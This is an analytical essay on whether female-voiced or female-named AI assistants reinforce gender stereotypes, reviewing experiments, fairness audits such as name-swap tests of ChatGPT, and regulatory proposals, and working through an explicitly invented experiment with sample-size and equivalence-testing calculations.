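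The evidence that users learn from this and apply it to women is much weaker. The nearest comparison is a study of image search, cited in *The Digital Mirror*, in which changing how results represented women and men shifted people's views about the real world. But a page of photographs of surgeons looks like evidence about who becomes a surgeon, so it's reasonable to learn from it, whereas Alexa's obedience is no evidence about how women behave. People might still absorb an association without thinking about it, as UNESCO feared, but the image study can't show that they do.

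### Why biased treatment isn't enough

Writers often support UNESCO's argument with figures on how people treat assistants. In Live Science, Vijeyarasa cites a 2023 experiment in which 18% of interactions with a female-looking agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male-looking one and 2% for a genderless robot. This suggests that a machine's apparent gender affects how people behave towards it. But the participants already had ideas about women, and the figures would look the same if the machine hadn't changed those ideas.

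Suppose 30 out of 100 Alexa owners already believe women should take orders, and only those 30 are rude to Alexa. Five years later, the same 30 still believe it. A researcher who counted insults would find many, although Alexa had changed nobody's mind. Counting insults would also miss some changes in belief. An owner who always says "please" could gradually come to expect more help from women than from men.

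Studies of how people describe gendered products have the same limitation. Reese reports that participants in Martin and Mason's research said male voice assistants "got things done" and called female ones "helpful", which are stereotypes about the assistants. Staloch reports that their car experiment assessed stereotypes about the cars. Neither result shows that anyone's opinion of women or men changed.

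Jurgis Karpus, who co-authored the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, said in Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* that human-like features risk "transferring and reinforcing" existing biases. The experiment supports the claim about transferring bias, since people treated the bots much as they treated humans with the same labels. It didn't test whether the bots reinforce bias, which would require measuring how people treated humans before and after dealing with the bots.

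Even the biased treatment is less consistent than it looked in 2025. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, repeated the game in which an AI manager awards a bonus, with 2,505 people and only AI managers. They also varied whether the manager seemed competent. In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a short description of the manager, and its gender made no significant difference to any of six ratings, even among people who hadn't won. Cui and Yasseri had earlier found that this group rated female AI more harshly.

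In the second experiment, participants saw a face instead of a description. Winners rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and more trustworthy than masculine-looking ones. But these were the only two significant gender differences out of twelve (six ratings each for winners and losers). Their p-values were 0.012 and 0.011, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for twelve tests. If dealing with female machines does affect what people believe about women, it isn't clear that the effect is always negative.

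### The direct tests

To test for stereotype spillover, researchers have to measure beliefs about people. They can measure activation, which is how readily a stereotype comes to mind, or endorsement, which is how far someone agrees with it. A woman's voice could make someone think of the word "caring" without making them more convinced that women are caring.

*Gender stereotypes and voice assistants* (2023) measured stereotype activation in two online experiments, with 140 and 397 participants. The researchers varied whether the assistant's voice was male, female or ambiguous, and also looked at the topic of conversation and the user's gender. They describe the findings as mixed. The topic had no effect, but the voice showed signs of a small one. The first experiment had only about 47 people per voice, so it could easily have missed or exaggerated a small effect.

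Even a clear effect of the voice would be hard to interpret, because any woman's voice might bring stereotypes to mind. A newsreader's might too, and that wouldn't be a good reason to stop women from reading the news. UNESCO is concerned about a female voice combined with servility, so a good test has to vary both.

*Designed to Please* (Feuer, 2026) is an undergraduate thesis from Claremont McKenna College in California, but its design is unusually well suited to testing UNESCO's argument. Feuer had 202 people plan a trip with a voice agent that was either male or female and either very sycophantic or not very. If UNESCO is right, users of the sycophantic female agent should have held the strongest stereotypes afterwards, but neither the agent's gender nor its sycophancy affected how far participants endorsed gender stereotypes, on explicit or implicit measures.

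The agent's sycophancy had no significant effect on anything else, including how warm the agent seemed and how much people trusted it, although the manipulation had worked. This makes the null result less informative, because if flattery didn't change people's opinion of the agent, it was unlikely to change their opinion of women in general.

In Feuer's thesis, men and women both felt more emotional trust in an agent of their own gender. Participants also rated the male agent warmer than the female one, the opposite of what Feuer had predicted. Feuer argues that these preferences undermine the idea that a female voice is a neutral default that suits everyone.

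According to ADAPT's notice for a talk by the psychologist Madeleine Steeds, *The Human-Computer Interaction@UCD Seminar*, there was little data on whether using female assistants is linked to stereotypical views. In 2025 Steeds, Claudy, Cowan and Suri released a preprint, *Do Voice Agents Affect People's Gender Stereotypes?* Han and colleagues cite it for the claim that people readily apply gendered expectations to AI on the basis of minimal cues. That claim is about how people see AI, so the citation doesn't show whether voice agents change how people see each other.

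### What one short session can't show

Feuer concludes that a single brief interaction is unlikely to reinforce stereotypes, and that the result doesn't resolve the wider concern. This is about right, though the experiment could also have missed a modest immediate effect. If half of the 202 participants heard a female assistant and half heard a male one, a simple comparison of the two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.28 standard deviations, so even a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a real effect of a quarter of a standard deviation.

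The bigger problem is that people use assistants for years. Whether tiny effects add up depends mostly on how long each one lasts. In a simple model, the total change in someone's beliefs after n days is:

total = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Here d is the change caused by one day's use, and r is the share of the accumulated change that remains the next day. Suppose d is 0.01 standard deviations, which is far too small to be detectable in any of these experiments. If 99% of the change remains each day, the total after a year is 0.97 standard deviations, a very large effect. If only half remains, the total never exceeds 0.02. In either case, the effect would be undetectable in a one-session experiment.

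The model assumes that the thousandth command affects a user as much as the first, which favours UNESCO's argument because people may stop noticing the voice. GCED Clearinghouse predicted in 2019 that many people would soon have more conversations with voice assistants than with their spouse, but a command such as "set a timer for ten minutes" probably shapes a user's view of women less than a conversation with a wife does.

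Another problem is that most adults who took part in an experiment in 2026 had probably been hearing female assistants for years. If Siri changed their beliefs, it may have done so long before the experiment, and a few more minutes with a female voice would add almost nothing. Such an experiment can measure the effect of a little more exposure, but not the effect of growing up or living with these products.

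A long-term study could deal with some of this by assigning households a male or a female voice at random and measuring beliefs again after a year. Random assignment is essential. If a survey found that owners of female-voiced assistants held more traditional views, that could be because people with traditional views prefer female voices.

Studying children would be especially informative because they have had less exposure and are still learning what women and men do. They may also be less certain that a voice assistant isn't a person. But they see real women every day, and a mother who is an engineer might easily influence their beliefs more than a smart speaker does. Studies of children and gendered robots have mostly examined which gender children perceive and which robots they prefer. There seems to be no long-term experiment on stereotype spillover in either children or adults.

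### Remove gender, reverse it, or leave it alone?

The case for removing gender cues doesn't depend on proof that they do harm. Without them, an assistant can still do its tasks, and users can't learn anything about women from hearing a female voice take orders. But removal has drawbacks. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* found that people rate products lower when an ambiguous voice describes them, and Reese reports that participants were less willing to buy a genderless voice assistant than a male or female one.

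Some users may also lose something useful if assistants are made gender-neutral. In *The Sound of Support* (Hwang and Won, 2024), gendered voice agents joined teams in which women or men were in the minority, and gave those members some of the benefits of a human teammate of the same gender. The benefits were limited for people who had experienced severe marginalisation. The effects were also mixed for men in the minority, who talked more with a male-sounding agent but focused less on the task.

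Yolande Strengers, a researcher at Monash University, objects that removing gender oversimplifies the problem. Much like Sutton, she argues that a device's gender comes from more than its voice, according to Thred's *Why are all AI assistants feminised*. She would rather "queer" female assistants, which she calls the "smart wife", so that they defy stereotypes instead of avoiding gender.

One compromise is for assistants to pick a voice at random or switch between several, a proposal mentioned in *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022). Each voice could still sound like a woman or a man, but users would hear men taking orders as often as women. If companies gave each new user a random voice and kept it, they would also create the comparison groups that researchers need. Switching voices for the same user would be less useful for research, because everyone would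 hear both.

Martin proposes going further and using gender to weaken stereotypes. She points out that seeing women run companies or teach science reduces negative stereotypes about women, and suggests that a male robot that helps with nursing, or a female one that does calculations, could have a similar effect. Her experiments didn't test this.

One objection is that a woman who teaches physics shows that women can teach physics, whereas a calculator with a female voice shows only that somebody chose that voice. But this objection applies equally to UNESCO's argument, since Alexa's obedience was also designed. If people learn about women from machines without asking whether the machines are good evidence, a brilliant female robot should help and a servile one should do harm. If they don't, neither should matter much, so in both cases it would be odd to be confident about the harm and dismiss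 the benefit.

Counter-stereotypical machines could have a weaker effect than stereotypical ones, even if both work in the same way. A helpful female assistant fits what many people already expect, while a female robot mathematician may strike them as an exception or a gimmick.

Han and colleagues cite research by Claudy and colleagues (2025) in which letting people select an AI's gender prompted some to correct for stereotypes, particularly women who chose counter-stereotypical agents in male-dominated fields. Giving users a choice therefore doesn't always reproduce stereotypes. But the women who chose these agents may have already rejected the stereotype, so their choices don't show that their beliefs changed.

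*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* warns about menus where two agents have the same personality and differ only in voice, because people can then choose only by which gender they prefer to hear in that role. Giving the second voice its own character, as the event-hosting team proposed, avoids this but is less practical for a phone with a dozen voices. It also makes any effect harder to study, because gender and personality then change together.

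A sceptic can reasonably conclude that effort spent on gendered assistants would be better spent elsewhere. UNESCO's report gives some support for this, because only one of its three parts is about voice assistants. The rest is about education and the digital skills gap, where the report had actual measurements. Women were 25% less likely than men to know how to use digital technology for basic purposes, and men were four times as likely to know how to program. A government with a limited budget has much better grounds for teaching girls to program than for addressing the gender of voice assistants.

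However, changing an assistant's default voice doesn't take money away from schools. Changing how it responds to insults also costs little, and there are reasons to do it that don't depend on spillover. Many of the women who use these products would rather not own a speaker that gives flirtatious replies to abuse.

### Should governments regulate it?

Vijeyarasa thinks voluntary changes won't be enough. In 2026 she called for laws that treat gendered harm as high-risk and require companies to assess how their products affect women and men, and to show that they have minimised any harm. Companies that fail would face penalties. She also wants better education in the technology industry. She doesn't think every female assistant is harmful, and mentions chatbots in Kenya that have improved young people's access to information about sexual and reproductive health.

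Vijeyarasa argues that current law does little to address the problem. The EU's AI Act requires risk assessments for high-risk uses and prohibits systems that pose an "unacceptable risk". She writes that most assistants won't count as high-risk, and that the Act doesn't treat stereotyping women or normalising verbal abuse as serious enough to prohibit. It would prohibit a voice assistant only in extreme cases, such as one that distorted a person's behaviour and promoted dangerous conduct. Canada requires gender-based impact assessments for government systems but not for private companies, and Australia plans to rely on its existing laws.

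The main objection is that these laws would regulate a harm that nobody has shown to exist. Vijeyarasa cites many figures on abuse, including 95,000 sexually harassing messages sent to a Brazilian bank's chatbot in one year. These figures show that people abuse chatbots, but none measures how those people then treat women. At one point she calls spillover into offline behaviour a risk, but she also writes that these interactions are "teaching users" that abusing "her" is acceptable, which is the claim that needs evidence.

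Vijeyarasa also argues that every sexist command feeds back into systems that shape future outputs. This can happen when a company trains a model on its users' conversations. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, began producing racist and misogynistic posts within 16 hours of its release in 2016. But insults don't change an assistant whose replies are scripted. Where the problem does occur, a regulator could address the model's outputs without deciding whether the assistant should have a woman's name.

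A supporter of regulation can reply that the evidence is missing partly because the companies control it. Amazon and Apple could randomly assign voices and survey users a year later far more easily than a university could, but they have no commercial reason to publish unwelcome results. This is a good argument for requiring large companies to run such tests or let outside researchers run them, but a weaker one for penalties, because a company can't show that it has minimised an effect until someone has established how to measure it.

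## How can one test whether an assistant's identity cues reinforce stereotypes?

Researchers have no agreed way to measure even the gender people perceive in an assistant, and many don't measure it. Seaborn and colleagues searched for studies of robots, chatbots and other agents from 2014 to 2024, and assessed 191 papers in full. In 54 of them, researchers varied an agent's gender without measuring whether participants perceived it.

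Those 54 papers are 28% of the 191, but this figure understates the problem because 60 of the 191 were not about an agent's gender. Counted alongside the 51 papers that qualified for the review, the 54 make up about half of the relevant research. Their results are hard to interpret because participants who treat "James" and "Julie" alike may have no bias, or may not have noticed the name.

The 51 papers also contain little evidence about names. Only 12 used a name to signal gender, whereas 27 used a voice and 27 used a body. Almost all included a female or a male agent, but just eight included one the researchers called neutral, and two included one they called ambiguous. Seven papers had no manipulation check, and another seven didn't report one.

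Many researchers who measured perceived gender used a single scale from masculine to feminine, on which "both" and "neither" look the same. Six of the reviewed papers avoided this problem by using separate scales for masculinity and femininity. People also choose the midpoint of a scale for other reasons, which is a good reason to ask them to explain their ratings. In Fadaei and colleagues' chat experiment, one participant explained a midpoint rating by writing that both men and women can enjoy basketball, which is a comment on the topic and not on the AI.

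In their guidelines, Seaborn and colleagues ask researchers to name the concept they are studying, define it, choose indicators that fit the definition, and report exactly how they measured them. If a company wants to know whether people think of its assistant as a woman, the concept is perceived gender, which the company might define as how masculine and how feminine users find the assistant. Suitable indicators would be the pronouns users choose for the assistant and their ratings of its masculinity and femininity on separate scales. The company would then publish the wording and timing of each question, along with the results. Researchers who study something else, such as trust, should still run and report a manipulation check if they vary an agent's gender.

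Seaborn and colleagues describe a good example, an experiment in which participants rated a genderless robot's gender twice, once as they saw it and once as they thought society would. People who don't want to admit to a stereotype may be willing to attribute it to everyone else.

Seaborn and colleagues leave the choice of measure for the field to settle later, so two teams could follow the guidelines fully and still produce results that aren't comparable.

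### No benchmark for the assistant's own cues

There doesn't seem to be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing models) for the effects of an assistant's own identity cues. Researchers have often given models gendered personas, but with different prompts and tasks each time.

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, a proposal from November 2026, is the closest thing to a test of whether identity cues reinforce stereotypes. It describes 15 standard prompts on matters such as emotional support and ethical judgement, and five scales for describing an agent's behaviour, one of which runs from collaborative to authoritative. A developer could change one gender cue in an agent's instructions, keep everything else the same, and see whether any score changed.

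The paper recommends scoring style separately from substance. In one of its comparisons, a sceptical character and an earnest one responded to a user whose coworker kept taking credit for their work. The characters sounded very different, but both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested nearly the same wording. Only the sceptical one also advised the user to document the evidence and then take it to a manager. A judge who only rated both answers as good advice would have missed this difference, so it helps to list each reply's recommendations and compare them.

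Fifteen prompts are probably too few to detect a small effect of gender. If each prompt counts as one observation, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, even if the developer ran each prompt many times.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, gave three models personas with a stated race and gender, then had the models fill in two questionnaires designed for people, one on aggression and one on submissiveness. Asian male personas scored as more submissive than White male ones on all three models.

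This audits an assistant's own identity, but questionnaires are a weak way to do it. One item on the aggression questionnaire is "I tell my friends openly when I disagree with them", but an assistant has no friends. The answer shows what the model predicts such a person would say, which may not match how the assistant behaves with a user. *Behavioral Assurance* also cites research in which models' questionnaire answers shifted with small changes in wording and failed to predict their behaviour.

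It is also unclear what a good result would be. Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 users of AI companions, some of whom disliked overt signs of race but still expected a companion's answers to be culturally distinctive. An assistant that answered identically under every identity would pass a strict swap test but disappoint these users.

### Why swapping the user's name answers a different question

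The largest swap test of a chatbot varied the user's name, not the assistant's. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI, studied whether the company's models are fair to their users, as opposed to people the models are asked to judge, such as job applicants. They took the first message from real conversations and generated new replies to it, changing only a stored line that gave the user's name. For gender, they used 15 women's names and 15 men's names, each given to one sex in more than 98% of US births.

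In one message, the user asked ChatGPT for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects about 95% of the time when the user was named Anthony, but only about half the time when the user was named Ashley.

A single pair of replies would show very little, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose ChatGPT had suggested each kind of project half the time to both users. In a quarter of random pairs, Ashley would still get education and Anthony engineering, purely by chance. In another quarter, it would be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore used this score:

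score = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that fit its reverse

In the imaginary case, the score is 25% − 25% = 0. With the actual percentages, it is about 47.5% − 2.5% = 45%, if the judge labels every such pair a harmful stereotype.

The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, as the judge. They didn't tell it which reply belonged to which name, and they replaced any mention of the user's name in the replies with a placeholder. They also had it judge every pair twice, with the replies in opposite orders, because it tended to favour one position regardless of content. Sometimes, by chance, ChatGPT refused to answer one user but not the other, and the judge often labelled this a harmful stereotype, so the researchers removed refusals and analysed them separately.

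The "ece" example is far from typical. Across 100,000 random chats, the quality of GPT-4o-mini's answers didn't differ detectably between women's and men's names. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas on older models. Requests to write a story produced the most stereotypes. A single user would find it hard to notice a rate of 0.1%, but it would still mean a million stereotyped replies in every billion.

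The last stage of training cut the stereotype scores to about a fifth of their earlier level on the tasks the researchers compared. Before that stage, when asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o-mini told a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the testing method had become part of its standard evaluations.

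These results show how ChatGPT treats Ashley compared with Anthony, but not whether both users would get different advice from an assistant called Clara than from one called Carl. An assistant could treat all its users the same and still be more deferential to them when it has a woman's name. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a system that automatically searches for questions that bring out bias. It has the same limitation because it also varies the identity in the user's question.

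Researchers could easily adapt OpenAI's method to test the assistant's name. Eloundou and colleagues published their system prompts, and the one for GPT-4o begins "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI". An outside researcher could replace "ChatGPT" with "Clara" or "Carl", leave out the user's name, and replay messages from the two public chat collections the study used. The researcher would then ask the judge which reply people would stereotypically expect from a female assistant, rather than which reply someone would stereotypically give to a woman.

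A researcher should compare an assistant named Clara with one named Carl rather than one named ChatGPT, because a product name can itself change a model's answers. The researcher would also need several names of each gender. Clara and Carl may differ in how old or posh they sound, so a single pair couldn't show whether gender caused a difference in the answers.

OpenAI's low rates are a poor guide to what this test would find. In the version of the experiment that outsiders can reproduce, the instructions said that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and that the model should acknowledge it only when a request was directly related to it. "You are Clara" has no such warning and defines the model's own identity. That could make the effect larger, but the effect could also be smaller because most requests have nothing to do with who is answering.

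### A worked example: Clara, Carl and Tiller

Suppose a company has built a text-only office assistant and is choosing between the names Clara, Carl and Tiller. It wants to know whether the name affects the gender people perceive, the model's answers, how people treat the assistant, or what they believe about women and men. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The company recruits 1,200 people and randomly assigns 400 of them to each version for a month. The model, the icon and the rest of the instructions are the same for everyone.

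**Perceived gender.** At the end of the month, the company asks people to describe the assistant to a colleague who has never used it, and counts how many write "she", "he" or "it". After that, it asks them to rate how masculine and how feminine the assistant seemed, on separate scales from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

| Name (invented data) | Wrote "she" | Wrote "he" | Masculine | Feminine |
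| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clara | 38% | 1% | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Carl | 1% | 31% | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Tiller | 3% | 9% | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The names Clara and Carl have the expected effect, though most people avoid a gendered pronoun even for them. Tiller's average is low on both the masculine and feminine scales, which suggests that most people saw it as neither. Its pronouns lean slightly male, with 36 people writing "he" and 12 writing "she". Those who wrote "he" may have been thinking of boats or farm machinery, or they may assume that any assistant is male.

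Testing whether the assistant's answers change with its name requires no participants. The company writes 200 workplace questions, such as how to ask for a raise, and asks the model each one ten times under each name, starting a new conversation every time. Raters who don't know the name score how assertive the advice is from 1 to 7. Clara's advice averages 4.31 and Carl's 4.43.

To find out whether the 0.12 gap between Clara and Carl is large, the company repeats the whole set of questions several times under the name Clara. If these runs typically differ from each other by 0.10, the gap could easily be noise. If they differ by only 0.02, the name probably matters. More repeats give a more exact picture of how the model answers those 200 questions, but not of how it would answer others, so they can't make up for having too few questions.

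The company should also score some of the participants' own conversations, in case people write to Clara and Carl differently and this changes the replies.

**Treatment.** Each participant divides £2 between themselves and the assistant, much as in the University of Limerick experiment. People give Clara 84p on average, Tiller 90p and Carl 92p, with a standard deviation of 40p. The 8p gap between Clara and Carl is 0.2 standard deviations. With 400 people per name, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 200 experiments.

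The company also counts how many people insulted the assistant at least once. This measure is more natural, but it needs far more participants because few people insult the assistant. Reliably detecting a difference between 2% and 3% would take about 3,800 people per name.

**Beliefs.** Before and after the month, participants say how far they agree, from 1 to 7, that women are naturally better suited than men to supporting roles. The effect of using Clara instead of Carl is:

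effect = (after − before for Clara's users) − (after − before for Carl's users)

Agreement rises from 3.10 to 3.18 among Clara's users and from 3.12 to 3.15 among Carl's, so the effect is 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05. Subtracting the change among Carl's users removes anything that affected both groups, such as a news story or answering the question a second time. If the standard deviation is 1.25, this effect is 0.04 standard deviations, which is tiny.

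The company has to survey even the people who stop using the assistant before the month is over. If people with strong views about women were more likely to give up on Clara, comparing only those who stayed could create or hide a difference, even though the random assignment was fair.

### How many people such a test needs

To plan an experiment, researchers first choose the smallest effect they want to be able to detect. They usually express it as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

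n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

The term z₁ depends on the significance level. If the researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, z₁ is 1.96. The term z₂ depends on power, the chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

With n people per group, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2/n), measured in standard deviations. To detect a real difference, d, 80% of the time, the experiment needs d to be z₁ + z₂ = 2.8 times that standard error. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives the number of people needed per group, n = 2 × (2.8/d)².

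With these values, 2(z₁ + z₂)² is about 15.7. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 15.7/0.04, or about 392 people per group, and detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many, about 1,570. An experiment with 100 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. The trip-planning experiment that found no effect of a sycophantic female agent on gender stereotypes had roughly 100 people per group. A real change in beliefs after one short conversation would probably be much smaller than 0.4.

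The company's 400 people per name are just enough to detect an effect of 0.2 between two names. But the company has three names, which makes three comparisons, and each could produce a false alarm. A standard correction divides the 5% risk by three, which raises z₁ to about 2.39 and the required sample to about 520 people per name.

Measuring beliefs beforehand greatly reduces the number of people needed, because much of the variation in their answers was there before they saw the assistant. If r is the correlation between people's answers before and after, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, that is 0.36, so detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 140 people per group instead of 392. But the earlier questions may reveal what the experiment is about, so the company could hide them in a longer survey a few weeks before anyone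 sees the assistant.

### Showing that a name makes no difference

A company can't rely on an ordinary significance test to show that its assistant is neutral, because a non-significant result can mean that too few people were tested to detect a difference. Almost any name could give a non-significant result if it were tested on ten people.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The company first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would consider too small to matter. It then has to show that the true difference is probably within that margin in both directions. With the usual 5% risk, the entire 90% confidence interval must lie inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method runs a one-sided 5% test at each end of the margin.

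Take the money that people gave to Tiller and Carl. The gap was 2p, or 0.05 standard deviations, and the interval is:

0.05 ± 1.645 × √(2/400) = 0.05 ± 0.12

The interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.17. If the company had chosen a margin of 0.2, it could say that people pay Tiller about the same as Carl. With only 100 people per name, the same gap would give an interval from −0.18 to 0.28. The difference would not be statistically significant, but the company couldn't claim equivalence either, so the result would be inconclusive.

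Whether an effect counts as neutral depends heavily on the margin. The invented effect on beliefs about women was 0.04, with an interval from about −0.03 to 0.11 after adjustment for people's earlier answers. That counts as neutral with a margin of 0.2 but not with a margin of 0.1. The stricter margin seems more appropriate here, because a product with millions of users could do harm even if its effect on each of them is small, and the effect might grow over years of use. For tips to a chatbot, 0.2 is probably strict enough.

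A company has an incentive to pick a wide equivalence margin once it has seen the data, so it should publish the margin and the reasons for it before the experiment starts. It will also need slightly more people than for an ordinary test. Even if the true difference is zero, showing equivalence with 80% power takes about 430 people per group for a margin of 0.2, and about 1,700 for a margin of 0.1.

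Large experiments can also produce results that look contradictory. With 5,000 people per group, a difference of 0.06 would be statistically significant but also well inside a margin of 0.2. The name would have a real effect, but the company had decided in advance that an effect this small would not matter.

### How such tests can mislead

Asking about gender can create the impression it is supposed to measure, especially if people have to choose between male and female. The company therefore asks for a free description first, and it should put all questions about gender after the division of money. One team in Seaborn and colleagues' review asked people whether they thought a robot had a gender and, if so, which. This question still brings up the subject, but people can answer no. Another option is to have people draw the assistant.

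Voice is easily confounded with the name. If Clara speaks in a woman's voice and Carl in a man's, the experiment measures the combined effect of both cues. A text-only test avoids this, but its results may not apply to a smart speaker. For a spoken assistant, the company would have to pair every name with every voice, including Clara with a man's. It could still estimate the name's average effect with the same total number of people. But testing whether that effect differs between the voices would take about four times as many, if the difference is as large as the average effect.

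Model judges have their own biases. When Eloundou and colleagues told GPT-4o which reply had gone to a woman and which to a man, it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they switched the labels, which was inconsistent. Hiding the labels largely fixed this for gender. On about 50 pairs of replies, GPT-4o's ratings then correlated at 0.86 with the average human ratings. For stereotypes about Hispanic people, the correlation was only 0.34. Models from other companies did not agree with people substantially better.

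A model that judges gender stereotypes well may still be a poor judge of other qualities, such as assertiveness. GPT-4o rated replies to users with women's names as simpler in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference, but its ratings of simplicity agreed only weakly with people's. The company should therefore have people score a sample of the same replies. It could also give the judge identical replies labelled "Clara" and "Carl" and check that the scores don't change.

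Averages can hide effects that point in opposite directions, so, as with the ambiguous voices, the company has to look at the full spread of Tiller's ratings. Likewise, if men gave Clara 10p less than Carl and women gave her 10p more, the overall gap would be close to zero, even though nobody had treated the two names alike. In the answers test, Clara's answers could be more cautious than Carl's about pay and bolder about health, but have the same average.

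Breaking the results down by user and by topic would reveal such patterns, but the more breakdowns the company examines, the more likely it is to find a striking difference that arose by chance. It should decide beforehand which breakdowns it will report, and repeat the experiment with new people before acting on any others.
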